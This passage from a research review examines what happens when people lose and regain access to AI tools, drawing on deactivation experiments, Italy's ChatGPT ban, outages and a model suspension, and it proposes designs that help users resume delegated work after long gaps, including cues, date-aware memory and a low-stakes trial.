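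The control group also stopped, for one day, because Zhao and colleagues wanted both groups to have similar expectations and similar reasons to stay in the study. People who have just given up AI may report a change because they guess that the researchers expect one, and a control group that gave up nothing would not have that reason. People also tend to drop out of demanding studies, so if only one group had to give something up, those who stayed in it might be unusually determined, which would make the comparison unfair.

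Dropout was uneven despite the one-day block. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 86% of the two-week group. This may be because the bonus for staying off AI was $80 for two weeks but only $5.71 for one day.

The social results were modest. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group during the two weeks, and the difference was 0.16 at the follow-up. The two-week group also saw more people in person during the two weeks. There was no significant effect on mood or time spent working.

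### Less use, according to the users

The follow-up survey reached 233 of the 306 people in the two-week group and 209 of the 319 in the one-day group. Of these, 326 also shared records of their ChatGPT use. The table shows how the two-week group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations. The last column gives approximate intervals calculated from the published p-values.

| Measure at the follow-up | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
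|---|---|---|
| Time spent on AI, self-reported | −0.43 | −0.69 to −0.18, or narrower |
| Intensity of use, self-reported | −0.28 | −0.44 to −0.11 |
| Time on ChatGPT, from records | −0.11 | −1.00 to +0.77 |
| Messages sent, from records | −0.04 | −0.42 to +0.35 |
| Sessions started, from records | −0.04 | −0.22 to +0.15 |

A difference of 0.43 is substantial. If answers followed a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group would have reported less use than about two-thirds of the one-day group. But none of the differences in the records was statistically significant.

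People may really have cut back by an amount the records were too imprecise to detect. The interval for time on ChatGPT includes a fall as large as the one people reported, but it is oddly wide for 326 people, so that figure may be on a different scale from the others. The number of sessions is more informative because its interval rules out a fall of more than about 0.2. Zhao and colleagues report inconsistent p-values for sessions, but either one would rule out a fall as large as 0.28.

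In the two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group spent an average of 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT than in the two weeks before it, or about five fewer minutes a day. They sent only about four fewer messages, which is very little for people who use ChatGPT every day. If they did cut their time on AI as much as they said, they must have opened ChatGPT almost as often but left sooner, or cut back mainly on other assistants, which the records don't cover.

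A change in how people saw their own use could also explain the difference. Someone who has managed without AI for two weeks may remember the times they decided not to ask it something and forget how often they still did. Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers, who had paid them to avoid AI and asked them to write about how their social lives had changed. The one-day block reduces this problem but can't remove it, because people have much more reason to report a lasting change after two weeks without AI than after one day.

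About a quarter of the two-week group and a third of the one-day group did not answer the follow-up, and they may also differ from those who did. For example, people who had gone straight back to heavy use might have been reluctant to say so.

The records are better evidence than the self-reports of what people did, and they show little sign of a large change in reliance on ChatGPT after two weeks away, though a small reduction is still possible. Comparing the answers and records of the same 326 people would show whether those who reported cutting back had done so. The researchers could also have offered a reward for accurately estimating the number of messages sent in the past week. If the difference in self-reports then disappeared, people had probably been giving the answer they thought was wanted; if it remained, they had probably misjudged their own use.

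### Feeling competent

At the follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. The autonomy difference is borderline after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Neither difference was significant at the end of the two weeks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these effects may take longer to develop. People may also have felt more capable because they had AI again and now knew they could manage without it.

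The competence questions measured how capable people felt, which is a poor guide to how well they can work, as some pilots in the FAA experiment showed. Zhao and colleagues list no measures of trust in AI, unaided skill or skill in operating ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how a two-week gap affects any of them. One survey came just as the two weeks ended, when most people had not yet gone back to AI. Adding a few questions about trust and a short task without AI would have provided the measurement on return that most studies lack.

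### What happened to the work

People who stop using AI for a while practise unaided only if they do the work themselves. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues studied what people did instead of using AI. At KAIST, a South Korean university, they asked ten heavy users of language models to go without them for four working days. The participants, who included students, a junior developer, an English tutor and a DJ, wrote in an online diary when they felt the urge to use a model, at least five times a day, and gave an interview afterwards.

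Some users asked other people for help, though many found this awkward. One was afraid of being called a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. Two found that people helped them more than the models did. Others accepted lower quality. A graduate student who usually had ChatGPT correct emails to a professor decided that the emails didn't need perfect English.

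Participants also dropped or postponed tasks. The graduate student said, "I've been putting things off", and planned to start those tasks now that the study was over. An undergraduate gave up organizing information that they would normally have given to a model. This student had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, and would not have joined the study if one had been due that week.

Postponed tasks could hide a real reduction in reliance in the ChatGPT records of people who had stopped for two weeks. Suppose a person normally gives an AI ten tasks a week. In a week without it, they ask colleagues about three, postpone four and do three alone. They have practised on only three tasks, and the following week they have fourteen to give the AI. Their use would then go up, even if they had decided to rely on it less. To check for this, researchers would need to record what happened to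 each task and look at use separately for each week after people return.

Participants did some of the work themselves, and felt that they understood it better and that it was more their own. Having less time also made them decide which tasks mattered. The same graduate student concluded that learning to code without help was not worth the effort for them as a researcher. A period without AI can therefore make someone more willing to delegate a particular task, because they have learned how much they dislike it or how little it matters to them.

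Oh and colleagues argue that the disruption shows how people have organized their work around AI and should not count as evidence of lost skill. Their study can't show whether they are right, because they did not test anyone's skill before or after the break. They also did not track people's use once the models were available again, and a sample of ten people who depended heavily on AI can't show how common each response is. But the diaries are useful evidence that a period without AI differs from a period of unaided practice.

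### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and people there could not officially use it again until 28 April. Unlike participants in a deactivation experiment, they had not agreed to stop. Researchers tested the effects of the ban by comparing Italian programmers with programmers in other countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

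*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. It counts new projects and changes to code over the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks during it and the four weeks after. The table shows how Italian users' activity changed from its level before the ban, relative to similar users in the other two countries.

| Time on GitHub | During the ban | After the ban |
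|---|---|---|
| All users | −6.4% | −0.7%, not significant |
| Newest quarter | −15.2% | −8.5%, weak evidence |
| Middle half | −5.0%, not significant | −0.9%, not significant |
| Longest-standing quarter | +0.4%, not significant | +7.1%, not significant |

Overall activity returned to its earlier level once people could use ChatGPT again. Bonabi and colleagues say the newest users did not fully recover, and they suggest a lasting disruption to how these users worked. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval for these users' activity after the ban runs from about 17% below its earlier level to 1% above it, and the differences between the three groups after the ban could easily be due to chance.

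Discussion of other people's code was 9.6% higher after the ban than before it. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT freed time for this, but people also had ChatGPT before the ban, so its return does not explain the increase. It was clear in only one of the four weeks, so it may be partly chance.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reached a different conclusion about newer users. They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no overall effect on output, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Output rose among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later. These users were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their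 changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these users down, or that it had been a distraction.

The two teams defined inexperience differently and used different comparison countries. Study length does not fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found the largest overall drop in the first week, which includes the four days the other team studied. We therefore can't say with confidence whether losing ChatGPT helped or harmed inexperienced programmers.

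An earlier version of the second study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much larger effect, with output falling by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovering. The 50% figure refers to the chance that a user who listed an employer or other organization would publish a new version of a program on a given day, which was normally only about 2%. Broader measures of output did not change significantly for these users. The 2024 paper replaced this version.

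Many Italians also tried to bypass the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of these tools by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had started using them by then. But the jump happened during that week, so this check is not convincing. If some of the Italian programmers kept using ChatGPT, losing it probably had a larger effect than either team measured.

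Neither team could see who had used ChatGPT before the ban or who went back to it. A return to normal output doesn't show that people relied on ChatGPT as much as before, since they could have found other ways to work. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so nobody had depended on it for long.

### Outages that delay work

Outages are more common than bans but usually much shorter. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, lists 5,868 incidents in 2025 and 2026 at 30 providers of AI and related services. It compares the timing of AI outages with the release of new automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when people publish programs and what those programs do.

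The table shows the estimated effect of an eight-hour outage, assuming that 100 operators would normally release a program each day.

| | Normal | With an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 100 | 67 |
| One day later | 100 | 82 |
| Two days later | 100 | 66 |
| Three days later | 100 | 123 |
| Total | 400 | 338 |

Programs already running traded as usual, and the same operators published other kinds of programs at their normal rate. Wu concludes that operators depended on AI to write and test trading programs, and that outages delayed the work. The second dip may reflect programs that were still at an earlier stage when the outage began.

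This fits the postponed tasks in the Korean diaries, but the rebound on the third day was not statistically significant. Over the four days, operators released about 15% fewer programs than expected. They may have released the missing programs later or abandoned them. Wu also couldn't see which operators used AI, or whether they switched to another provider.

Losing an AI doesn't slow everyone down. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it failed. They may have learned routines they could follow without it, whereas a programmer may need the AI to write each new piece of code.

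An outage of a few hours is more like a pause than an interaction gap, since people have little time to forget anything. These results are evidence of how much people depend on AI at a given moment, and they suggest that some of the use just after an outage is delayed work. They don't show how trust or reliance changes after a long absence.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, programmers lost access to an AI model for almost three weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend it and the closely related Mythos 5 under export controls. Access to the two models began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

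Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 GitHub users who had named Fable 5 in at least one proposed code change during the model's first three days. Anthropic's coding tool can add the model's name to a change, so Hua could see which models people used before, during and after the suspension.

| Period | Changes made with Anthropic's tool that named Fable 5 | All proposed changes per person per day |
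|---|---|---|
| Before release | – | 4.8 |
| First three days | 82.3% | – |
| Suspension | 0.9% | 5.0 |
| 2–15 July, after its return | 26.9% | 5.2 |

These programmers did not slow down during the suspension. They had a close substitute in Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, which was named in about three-quarters of the changes in the table's middle column. Access to Fable 5 also made no significant difference to how often projects accepted changes within a week. But the programmers approved most of their own changes, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality.

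People may have had less opportunity to use Fable 5 after the break, so the fall from 82.3% to 26.9% is not clear evidence that they relied on it much less. According to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026), subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, and needed separate credits after that. The return also coincided with a US holiday and the release of another new model, Sonnet 5.

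The starting figure was also unusually high, because Hua selected programmers who had used the model in its first few days, when people try out a new model. Their use would probably have fallen over the following month even without a suspension. The later figure may be too low. About a third of the changes after the model's return did not name any model, and most of those came from one person who had customized the label. Without that person's unlabelled changes, the share naming Fable 5 would be about 37%.

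The labelled changes were also only a small part of these programmers' work. Of all the changes they proposed, labelled or not, 14% named Fable 5 in its first three days and 2% did after it came back. These figures may undercount use, because people could have used the model without leaving a label.

Every customer lost Fable 5 at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Most of the programmers kept using AI, so their behaviour shows how people return to a particular model, under new limits and prices, after using a substitute. They had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it, which gave them little time to build habits around it or learn where it failed. People who lose a model after a year of daily use may be much keener to return to it.

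## Designs that help a person resume after a long gap

Many returning users have a stalled project to pick up. They have to remember what they were doing, decide whether they still want to do it, and find out what has changed. Refreshers and simulator sessions can restore lost skill, but they don't cover where a person left off. The programmers who regained Fable 5 in July 2026 had no stalled project because they had kept working with another model.

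Designers have proposed reminders of unfinished work, messages tailored to people who have lapsed, assistants that maintain a relationship with the user between meetings, and memory systems that account for how old each stored memory is. Hardly anyone has tested these designs on people returning to an automated system after months away.

### Cues for unfinished work

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, offer an explanation of how people lose their place. Earlier theories often treated goals as a stack, in which finishing one goal automatically brings back the one beneath it. Altmann and Trafton argue that goals fade and compete like any other memories, and that a person acts on whichever goal is most active at the time. They calculate a goal's activation as

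*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

where *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, *T* is the goal's age in seconds and ln is the natural logarithm. The model assumes that someone concentrating on a goal brings it to mind ten times a second, so a second and a half of concentration makes *n* equal to 15. The table shows what happens if the person then stops thinking about it.

| Age of the goal | Activation |
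|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 2.5 |
| 7 seconds | 1.7 |
| 1 hour | −1.4 |
| 1 day | −3.0 |
| 3 months | −5.2 |

In the model, people generally can't retrieve a goal whose activation is below zero. This goal's activation reaches zero after 225 seconds, or just under four minutes.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and form a new goal about every seven seconds. The model suggests that people should spend one or two seconds fixing each goal in memory. If they spend less, they lose the goal before they can use it, and if they spend more, old goals interfere with new ones. People took about 2.4 seconds per goal, which leaves some time to work out the next one.

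The last rows of the table apply the formula far beyond what that test covered. Taken literally, the formula implies that less than five minutes of concentration would keep a goal above zero for three months. That is hard to believe, and the calculation leaves out competition from everything else the person has thought about since.

The model's account of cues is more useful to a designer. A cue is anything that brings a goal back to mind by raising its activation, such as a half-written sentence on the screen. It works only if the person noticed the cue and thought of the goal together before stopping, so a reminder that first appears when the person returns has no such link. Altmann and Trafton therefore suggest that a person can use the few seconds between an alert and the interruption, such as while a phone rings, to find a cue and connect it with the goal.

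A person going on planned leave has plenty of time to prepare for the gap, but someone who loses access to a system because of an outage or a sudden ban may have none. The system therefore has to save whatever was on the screen.

Laboratory tests of these ideas involve very short interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones found that people solving simple puzzles took longer to retrieve a goal when they had suspended it for longer, and also when the interruption was more complex. Altmann and Trafton (2007) found that response times fell over about the first 15 seconds after people returned to a task. Someone returning to a project after three months will need much longer to recover.

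### Programmers finding their place

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 sessions of real work recorded by 85 programmers. They treated any break of at least 15 minutes as the end of a session. Programmers made their first change within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

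For 12 of the programmers, the recordings also showed how they moved around the code. They went straight back to the section they had last edited in 7.5% of sessions. In about another 10%, they looked elsewhere first and then returned to it. When they continued in the same section, they started within a minute in 35% of cases. Reopening a project where the person left off is therefore a good cue when the next change belongs there, but in 83% of sessions it belonged somewhere else.

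The delays are an upper limit on the time programmers spent recovering, because some were starting a new task or looking for a bug, and the recordings did not separate these from resumed work. The software also could not record paper notes or web searches. Parnin and Rugaber did not compare short breaks with long ones, so the figures don't measure how much harder it is to return after a month than after a lunch break.

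Programmers have their own ways of leaving cues. Many write a comment that begins with "TODO", but nothing makes them look at it later. Some deliberately leave an error that stops the program from building. They can't miss the error when they return, but it prevents them from doing other work on the same code in the meantime. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure*, suggest aids that avoid this trade-off:

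- For a forgotten intention, a reminder that appears when a condition is met, such as a colleague finishing their part.
- For a change that affects many places in the code, markers that show which places the programmer has already dealt with.
- For a forgotten sequence of events, an account of past work in the order it happened.

In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers, who relied heavily on notes, and then tested two automatic cues in a controlled laboratory study. One cue summarized a programmer's recent activity by listing parts of the program. The other showed snippets of code in the order the programmer had worked on them. Programmers with either cue completed their tasks twice as often as those who had only notes.

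People strongly preferred the snippets, although both cues worked about equally well. The memory model suggests why the snippets might do better after a longer gap, since they show people what they saw before they stopped. A new summary may be accurate but contain nothing that the person associates with the goal.

*Supporting interrupted programming tasks with memory-based aids* (Parnin, 2014) reports similar gains from tools based on this research. With these tools, programmers recalled nearly twice as many past events as they did with traditional tools, and remembered to carry out nearly twice as many intended actions.

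### When an agent did the work

An AI agent can save its files, its conversation with the user and a log of its actions, then write a summary when the user comes back. The saved files let the agent resume its work, but the user may still not know what it is doing or why.

A person who delegates work may never have learned the details, rather than having forgotten them. A programmer who accepted a function from an agent without reading it needs an explanation of why it is there, whereas a reminder could be enough for someone who wrote it. In the formula, *n* is zero for the programmer who never read the function, and no cue can revive a goal that the person never had. The studies of programmers came before such agents, so the doubled success rate may not carry over to programmers who use them.

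Summaries also become harder to check as the gap gets longer. A person would probably notice after ten minutes if a summary gave the wrong reason for a decision, but after three months they might accept it because they no longer remember the real reason. An agent can reduce this risk by linking each statement in its summary to the original message or file.

To compare summaries with extracts from the original record, researchers could have people work on a project with an agent for a week and then leave it for a month. When they returned, half would get a summary and half would get extracts, and everyone would explain what remained to be done. The researchers would plant one false statement in both versions and see who caught it, because a summary that helped people start quickly but on a false premise would be worse than a slower start.

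### Design for lapses

Cues about unfinished work help only people who want to finish it. In *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps*, Epstein, Caraway and colleagues (2016) surveyed 193 people who had stopped tracking their physical activity, location or spending, and interviewed 12 people. The table shows the reasons for stopping given by people who answered the survey about life after tracking.

| Main reason for stopping | Activity | Location | Spending |
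|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records took too much effort | 46% | 43% | 57% |
| They did not want to hold or share the data | 3% | 45% | 2% |
| They had learned enough | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| Their life had changed | 13% | 2% | 11% |
| The data made them uncomfortable | 6% | 0% | 5% |
| They doubted the data | 6% | 10% | 0% |

Some of these people did not need a design to help them resume. Those who stopped tracking their spending because they had learned enough all said they still used what they had learned, and one compared the software to training wheels. A third of the people who had tracked their location stopped because of concerns about their data and felt free afterward. A message urging them to return would remind them why they left.

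Others wished they had kept going. People who had tracked their activity often felt guilty about stopping, and 16 people across the survey planned to start again. Epstein and colleagues suggest offering them a programme for restarting, such as one for taking up exercise again, instead of notifications about missing data. They did not test this. One person they interviewed had stopped using a finance app five years earlier and was still ignoring its emails.

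In a companion study, *Reconsidering the Device in the Drawer*, Epstein, Kang and colleagues measured reactions to messages after long gaps. They recruited 141 people who had stopped using a Fitbit, a wearable step counter. Those recruited through a paid survey site had last used it an average of seven months earlier, and the rest an average of nine months. The gaps ranged from a week to more than two and a half years.

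| How people looked back on tracking | Number of people | Would use a Fitbit again |
|---|---|---|
| With guilt or frustration | 70 | 97% |
| With conflicting feelings | 45 | 76% |
| As useless or unpleasant | 21 | 24% |
| As something they had learned from and no longer needed | 5 | 20% |

About three-quarters of the whole group were willing to return to tracking. Epstein and colleagues showed them charts of their own past steps, each randomly paired with one of seven messages. People who felt guilty or frustrated found a suggestion to start again more encouraging than a message saying that they no longer needed to track. Those who had found tracking useless or unpleasant rated the suggestion as less informative, and one objected to being asked to do "something I consciously chose to stop doing". The same message can therefore help one returning user and annoy another, and designers can't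 predict the reaction from the number of days since the person's last use.

People generally preferred a reminder of past successes to a question about what had kept them from walking more, which several called judgmental. They also responded better to hearing that they had walked more than 70% of users than to hearing that 30% had walked more than them, although the facts are identical.

The most useful chart depended on how long someone had worn the device. People with less than about four months of data preferred averages by hour or day of the week, which helped them learn about their habits. Long-term users already knew their habits and preferred to see their history over months and years.

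These ratings are unusual in this field because they came after real gaps in use. But Epstein and colleagues measured what people thought of the messages, not whether anyone started wearing the device again. About half of those in the guilty or frustrated group had stopped because their Fitbit was lost or broken, so encouragement alone would not let them resume.

The records also show how often people returned, which is a better measure. Fifty of the 141 people had gone back to their Fitbit at least twice after breaks of at least 30 days. One said they "easily start and stop". For people like this, a break is part of normal use, and a device that works when they pick it up again may help more than any message.

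A step counter also takes little skill to use. Forgetting how to use one might result in a miscounted walk, but a person who forgets the limits of an agent that pays invoices could lose money. Praise for past successes could even do harm in that case, because it may raise the person's confidence without restoring any skill. Some pilots in the FAA experiment were already more confident than their performance justified.

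### Continuity between meetings

A system can also treat each visit as part of one continuing relationship. The Relational Agents Group, led by Timothy Bickmore, develops animated characters that remember past conversations and manage what people expect from future ones. One is Laura, an exercise adviser. Such an adviser might ask whether a sore knee has healed since Tuesday and then mention tomorrow's walk.

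Bickmore and Picard's *Subtle Expressivity by Relational Agents* describes an agent designed to meet users repeatedly over a month. Their *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* evaluates the first such agent in a controlled experiment with 101 users. Bickmore and Picard were interested in long-term relationships between people and computers partly because earlier research had associated good relationships with trust and better learning.

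A month of repeated meetings tests how to keep a relationship going, not how to restart one after a long absence. It also doesn't show which part of the design would help a returning user. When an adviser mentions a user's sore knee, it seems friendly, but it also reminds the user what they were working on. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing a friendly adviser that remembers nothing with a curt one that remembers everything. If people resumed equally well with the curt one, designers could include the memory and leave out the friendly manner.

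Robots can remember people in simpler ways. For *Feeding the Coffee Habit*, Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023) installed a robot barista in a university common room for six weeks. The robot recognized customers by their loyalty cards and offered each one their most frequent order, with a question such as "Would you like your usual cappuccino today?" It also avoided repeating small talk.

People rated their satisfaction 7.25 out of 10 on average across 112 visits. Their average score on a five-point scale of negative attitudes to robots barely changed, from 2.39 at the start to 2.40 at the end. The study had no comparison robot without memory, so these figures can't show what the memory contributed. They also leave out most of the people who stopped visiting. Only 21 of the 53 people who signed up completed the surveys at both the start and the end, and those who stopped visiting had little reason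 to fill in the last one. A study of returning customers would need to find those people.

The coffee robot asks whether the customer wants the drink it remembers, so the customer can correct it. Making the cappuccino without asking would save a few seconds but sometimes waste a cup.

### When continuity becomes pressure

Relational design can make people feel bad about taking a break. If an adviser says it is looking forward to tomorrow, a person who skips a day may feel they are letting someone down. Many lapsed Fitbit users felt guilty even though their device had never displayed a message saying it missed them.

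According to Khan, trust responds quickly to a robot's performance, while a bond builds slowly and can survive the robot's failures. Khan points to care home residents who became distressed when staff removed a robotic seal called PARO, although they had never relied on it for any task. A person may therefore return to a companion because of the bond, even if it no longer gives good advice.

Developers can unintentionally worsen overreliance. Many tune adaptive robots to increase engagement, and a user who has bonded with a robot stays close, seems happy and keeps coming back. The robot's engagement measurements will therefore look excellent even if the user relies on it more than its performance justifies. For such users, Khan recommends making the robot's mistakes and uncertainty easy to see and, if the person is vulnerable, alerting a carer. Khan bases this recommendation on other people's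 findings, and nobody has tested it on users returning after a gap.

These attachments can be strong. After Replika's developer changed its companion chatbot in 2023, many users wrote about the change as a loss. Their posts show that some people would be easy to pressure into staying, but not that the app pressured anyone. Breaks may also be worth protecting. In the experiment with ChatGPT users, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for a day, so they could have missed this benefit if a message had persuaded them not to take the break.

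To tell whether a companion app's goodbye is helpful or manipulative, researchers would have to ask users in advance how often they wanted to use the app. They could then randomly vary the goodbye and see whether people's use moved closer to their own plan or further from it. Counting visits isn't enough, because both kinds of goodbye could bring people back sooner.

Designers can avoid much of the difficulty of resuming after a long gap by having an assistant save the user's context until they return. For example, an assistant can remember a user's sore knee for six months without messaging them about it. When the user opens the app again, it can offer to continue from there without reproaching them for how long they were away.

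### Memory with a date on it

If an assistant recorded a user's sore knee six months ago, that record may no longer be accurate. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a paper on vehicles with AI agents, argues that a vehicle's memory should keep records of serious failures and corrections but update outdated expectations.

An agent needs to treat failures differently from preferences because failures are rare. If it keeps only recent or frequent events, it will soon discard the one time the car misread a lane closure, which may be the most important thing for the driver to know. Preferences come up all the time, so an agent that counts them can keep them for too long.

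Suppose the coffee robot offers whichever drink a customer has ordered most often and never discards old orders. If a customer orders 20 cappuccinos, then goes away for the summer and gives up milk, the robot will keep suggesting a cappuccino until the customer has ordered 21 black coffees. At one free cup a day, that takes about a month of working days.

People who use an assistant regularly correct what it believes about them without much effort, but those corrections stop during a gap. The gap may also mean that something has changed, since some of the people who stopped tracking did so after an illness, a divorce or a new job. An assistant should therefore probably be less sure of what it knows about someone who has been away for three months than about someone who has used it every day but whose habits it last checked three months ago.

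The paper also distinguishes a driver's preferences from what they can currently do. A vehicle may correctly record that a driver likes brisk acceleration, but that doesn't show whether the driver is ready to take the wheel. Skill also fades, so a record of competence can become outdated even when the recorded preferences are still correct. If the hire car recorded its driver as experienced in April, it might leave out explanations the driver needed in October.

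### When to ask again

Checking every stored fact would make returning tedious. A simple rule is for the system to ask the person about a fact only when the chance that it is out of date, multiplied by the harm of acting on outdated information, is greater than the inconvenience of asking.

Suppose it takes a user ten seconds to answer a question and two minutes to undo a wrong assumption. The assistant should ask once the chance that the fact has changed exceeds one in twelve, or about 8%. The table gives two invented examples in which the chance of a change is the same each month.

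| Stored fact | Chance of a change each month | Chance that it is out of date after three months | When to start asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which project comes first | 10% | 27% | After about 25 days |
| How to write dates | 1% | 3% | After nearly nine months |

A single expiry date for all of an assistant's memories would be a poor design. After a three-month gap, the assistant should ask whether the user's project has changed, but it can keep using the same date format. If a mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier, would take a day to undo, the assistant should ask even when the chance of a change is tiny. Estimating these chances is the hard part in practice, and an assistant would need records of how often returning users corrected it.

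A record of an old failure also needs a date and a software version number. An update may have fixed the problem, so a permanent warning could make people avoid something that now works. Deleting the warning is riskier, because the update may have changed something else. The assistant could keep the record and mark it as untested on the new version until someone tests it.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* warns that a pleasant conversation after a failure could win back a driver's acceptance before the car drives any better. To judge whether the renewed trust is justified, researchers should look at which tasks the driver later delegates and how closely they watch the car, as well as what they say.

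The paper reports no experiment but proposes comparing agents with a lasting memory, a memory of recent events only, and no memory. The test would include changes in what the car can do and in what the driver wants, and would record the software and memory versions so that researchers could trace any harm to its cause. The agent without a memory is especially important for studying gaps. It is slow because it has to ask about everything, but it can't act on an outdated picture of the driver. If it did better after six months than the agent with a lasting memory, designers would know that the lasting memory was now making the agent perform worse.

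### An illustration: returning after three months

In this invented example, a registrar at a small museum is using an AI agent to merge two catalogues that describe 4,000 objects. The agent proposes pairs of records that seem to describe the same object, and the registrar accepts or rejects each pair. After 2,600 objects, the registrar goes on leave for three months. During that time the developer updates the agent twice, and a colleague corrects 90 records by hand.

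The agent opens the pair of records that the registrar was considering. It shows the last ten decisions in order, with extracts from the original records, and the registrar's own note, "two of the fans may be one fan". It does not start merging again. A short summary lists what remains, and each statement links to the record behind it.

The agent first asks whether the registrar still wants to finish the merger, or would rather export the work so far or close the project. The museum may have bought a different system in the meantime, which would leave nothing to resume. If the registrar wants to continue, the agent asks whether the deadline has moved and whether the museum still prefers the older catalogue's numbering. It doesn't ask about the date format, because that rarely changes and is easy to correct.

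The agent lists the colleague's 90 corrections and compares its current version with the one the registrar used in March. It also discloses that in February it merged the records of two different teapots because they had come from the same donor, and that nobody has checked whether the new version still makes this mistake.

**Low-stakes trial.** Working on a copy of the catalogue, the registrar judges 20 pairs alone and then sees the agent's answers. These pairs are chosen from a type of record the registrar had stopped checking, such as coins, which the old version always got right. A few more pairs resemble the teapots.

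The registrar should judge the pairs before seeing the agent's answers, because agreeing with a suggestion is easier than making a decision and would reveal less about what the registrar has forgotten. The exercise also gives the registrar some practice. If the registrar and the agent disagree, either could be wrong, so the registrar looks at the object itself or asks the colleague.

Twenty pairs are likely to reveal a large change in the agent but will often miss a small one. If the new version gets 10% of coins wrong, 20 pairs have an 88% chance of including at least one error. If it gets 2% wrong, the chance is only 33%, so the registrar should keep checking a sample of coins for a few weeks after the real work resumes.

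The steps rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Step | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Restore recent decisions | Automatic cues doubled programmers' success rate compared with notes, according to DeLine and Parnin | A test after months away from work that an agent did |
| Ask whether to continue | Lapsed Fitbit users wanted different messages, according to Epstein and colleagues | A measure of who actually returned, and whether they were glad they did |
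| Ask about old preferences | The argument in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* | Any experiment |
| Disclose changes to the agent | Incompatible updates made people and an AI perform worse together | A test of whether a notice prevents this after a gap |
| Try some cases at low stakes | Short refreshers helped people run a simulated plant, and novices quickly relearned to control a simulated airliner | A test with an AI adviser whose answers may be wrong |

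A registrar with only ten minutes should spend them on the trial, because it can show both whether their skill has faded and whether the agent has changed, which even a perfect summary of March's work would not.
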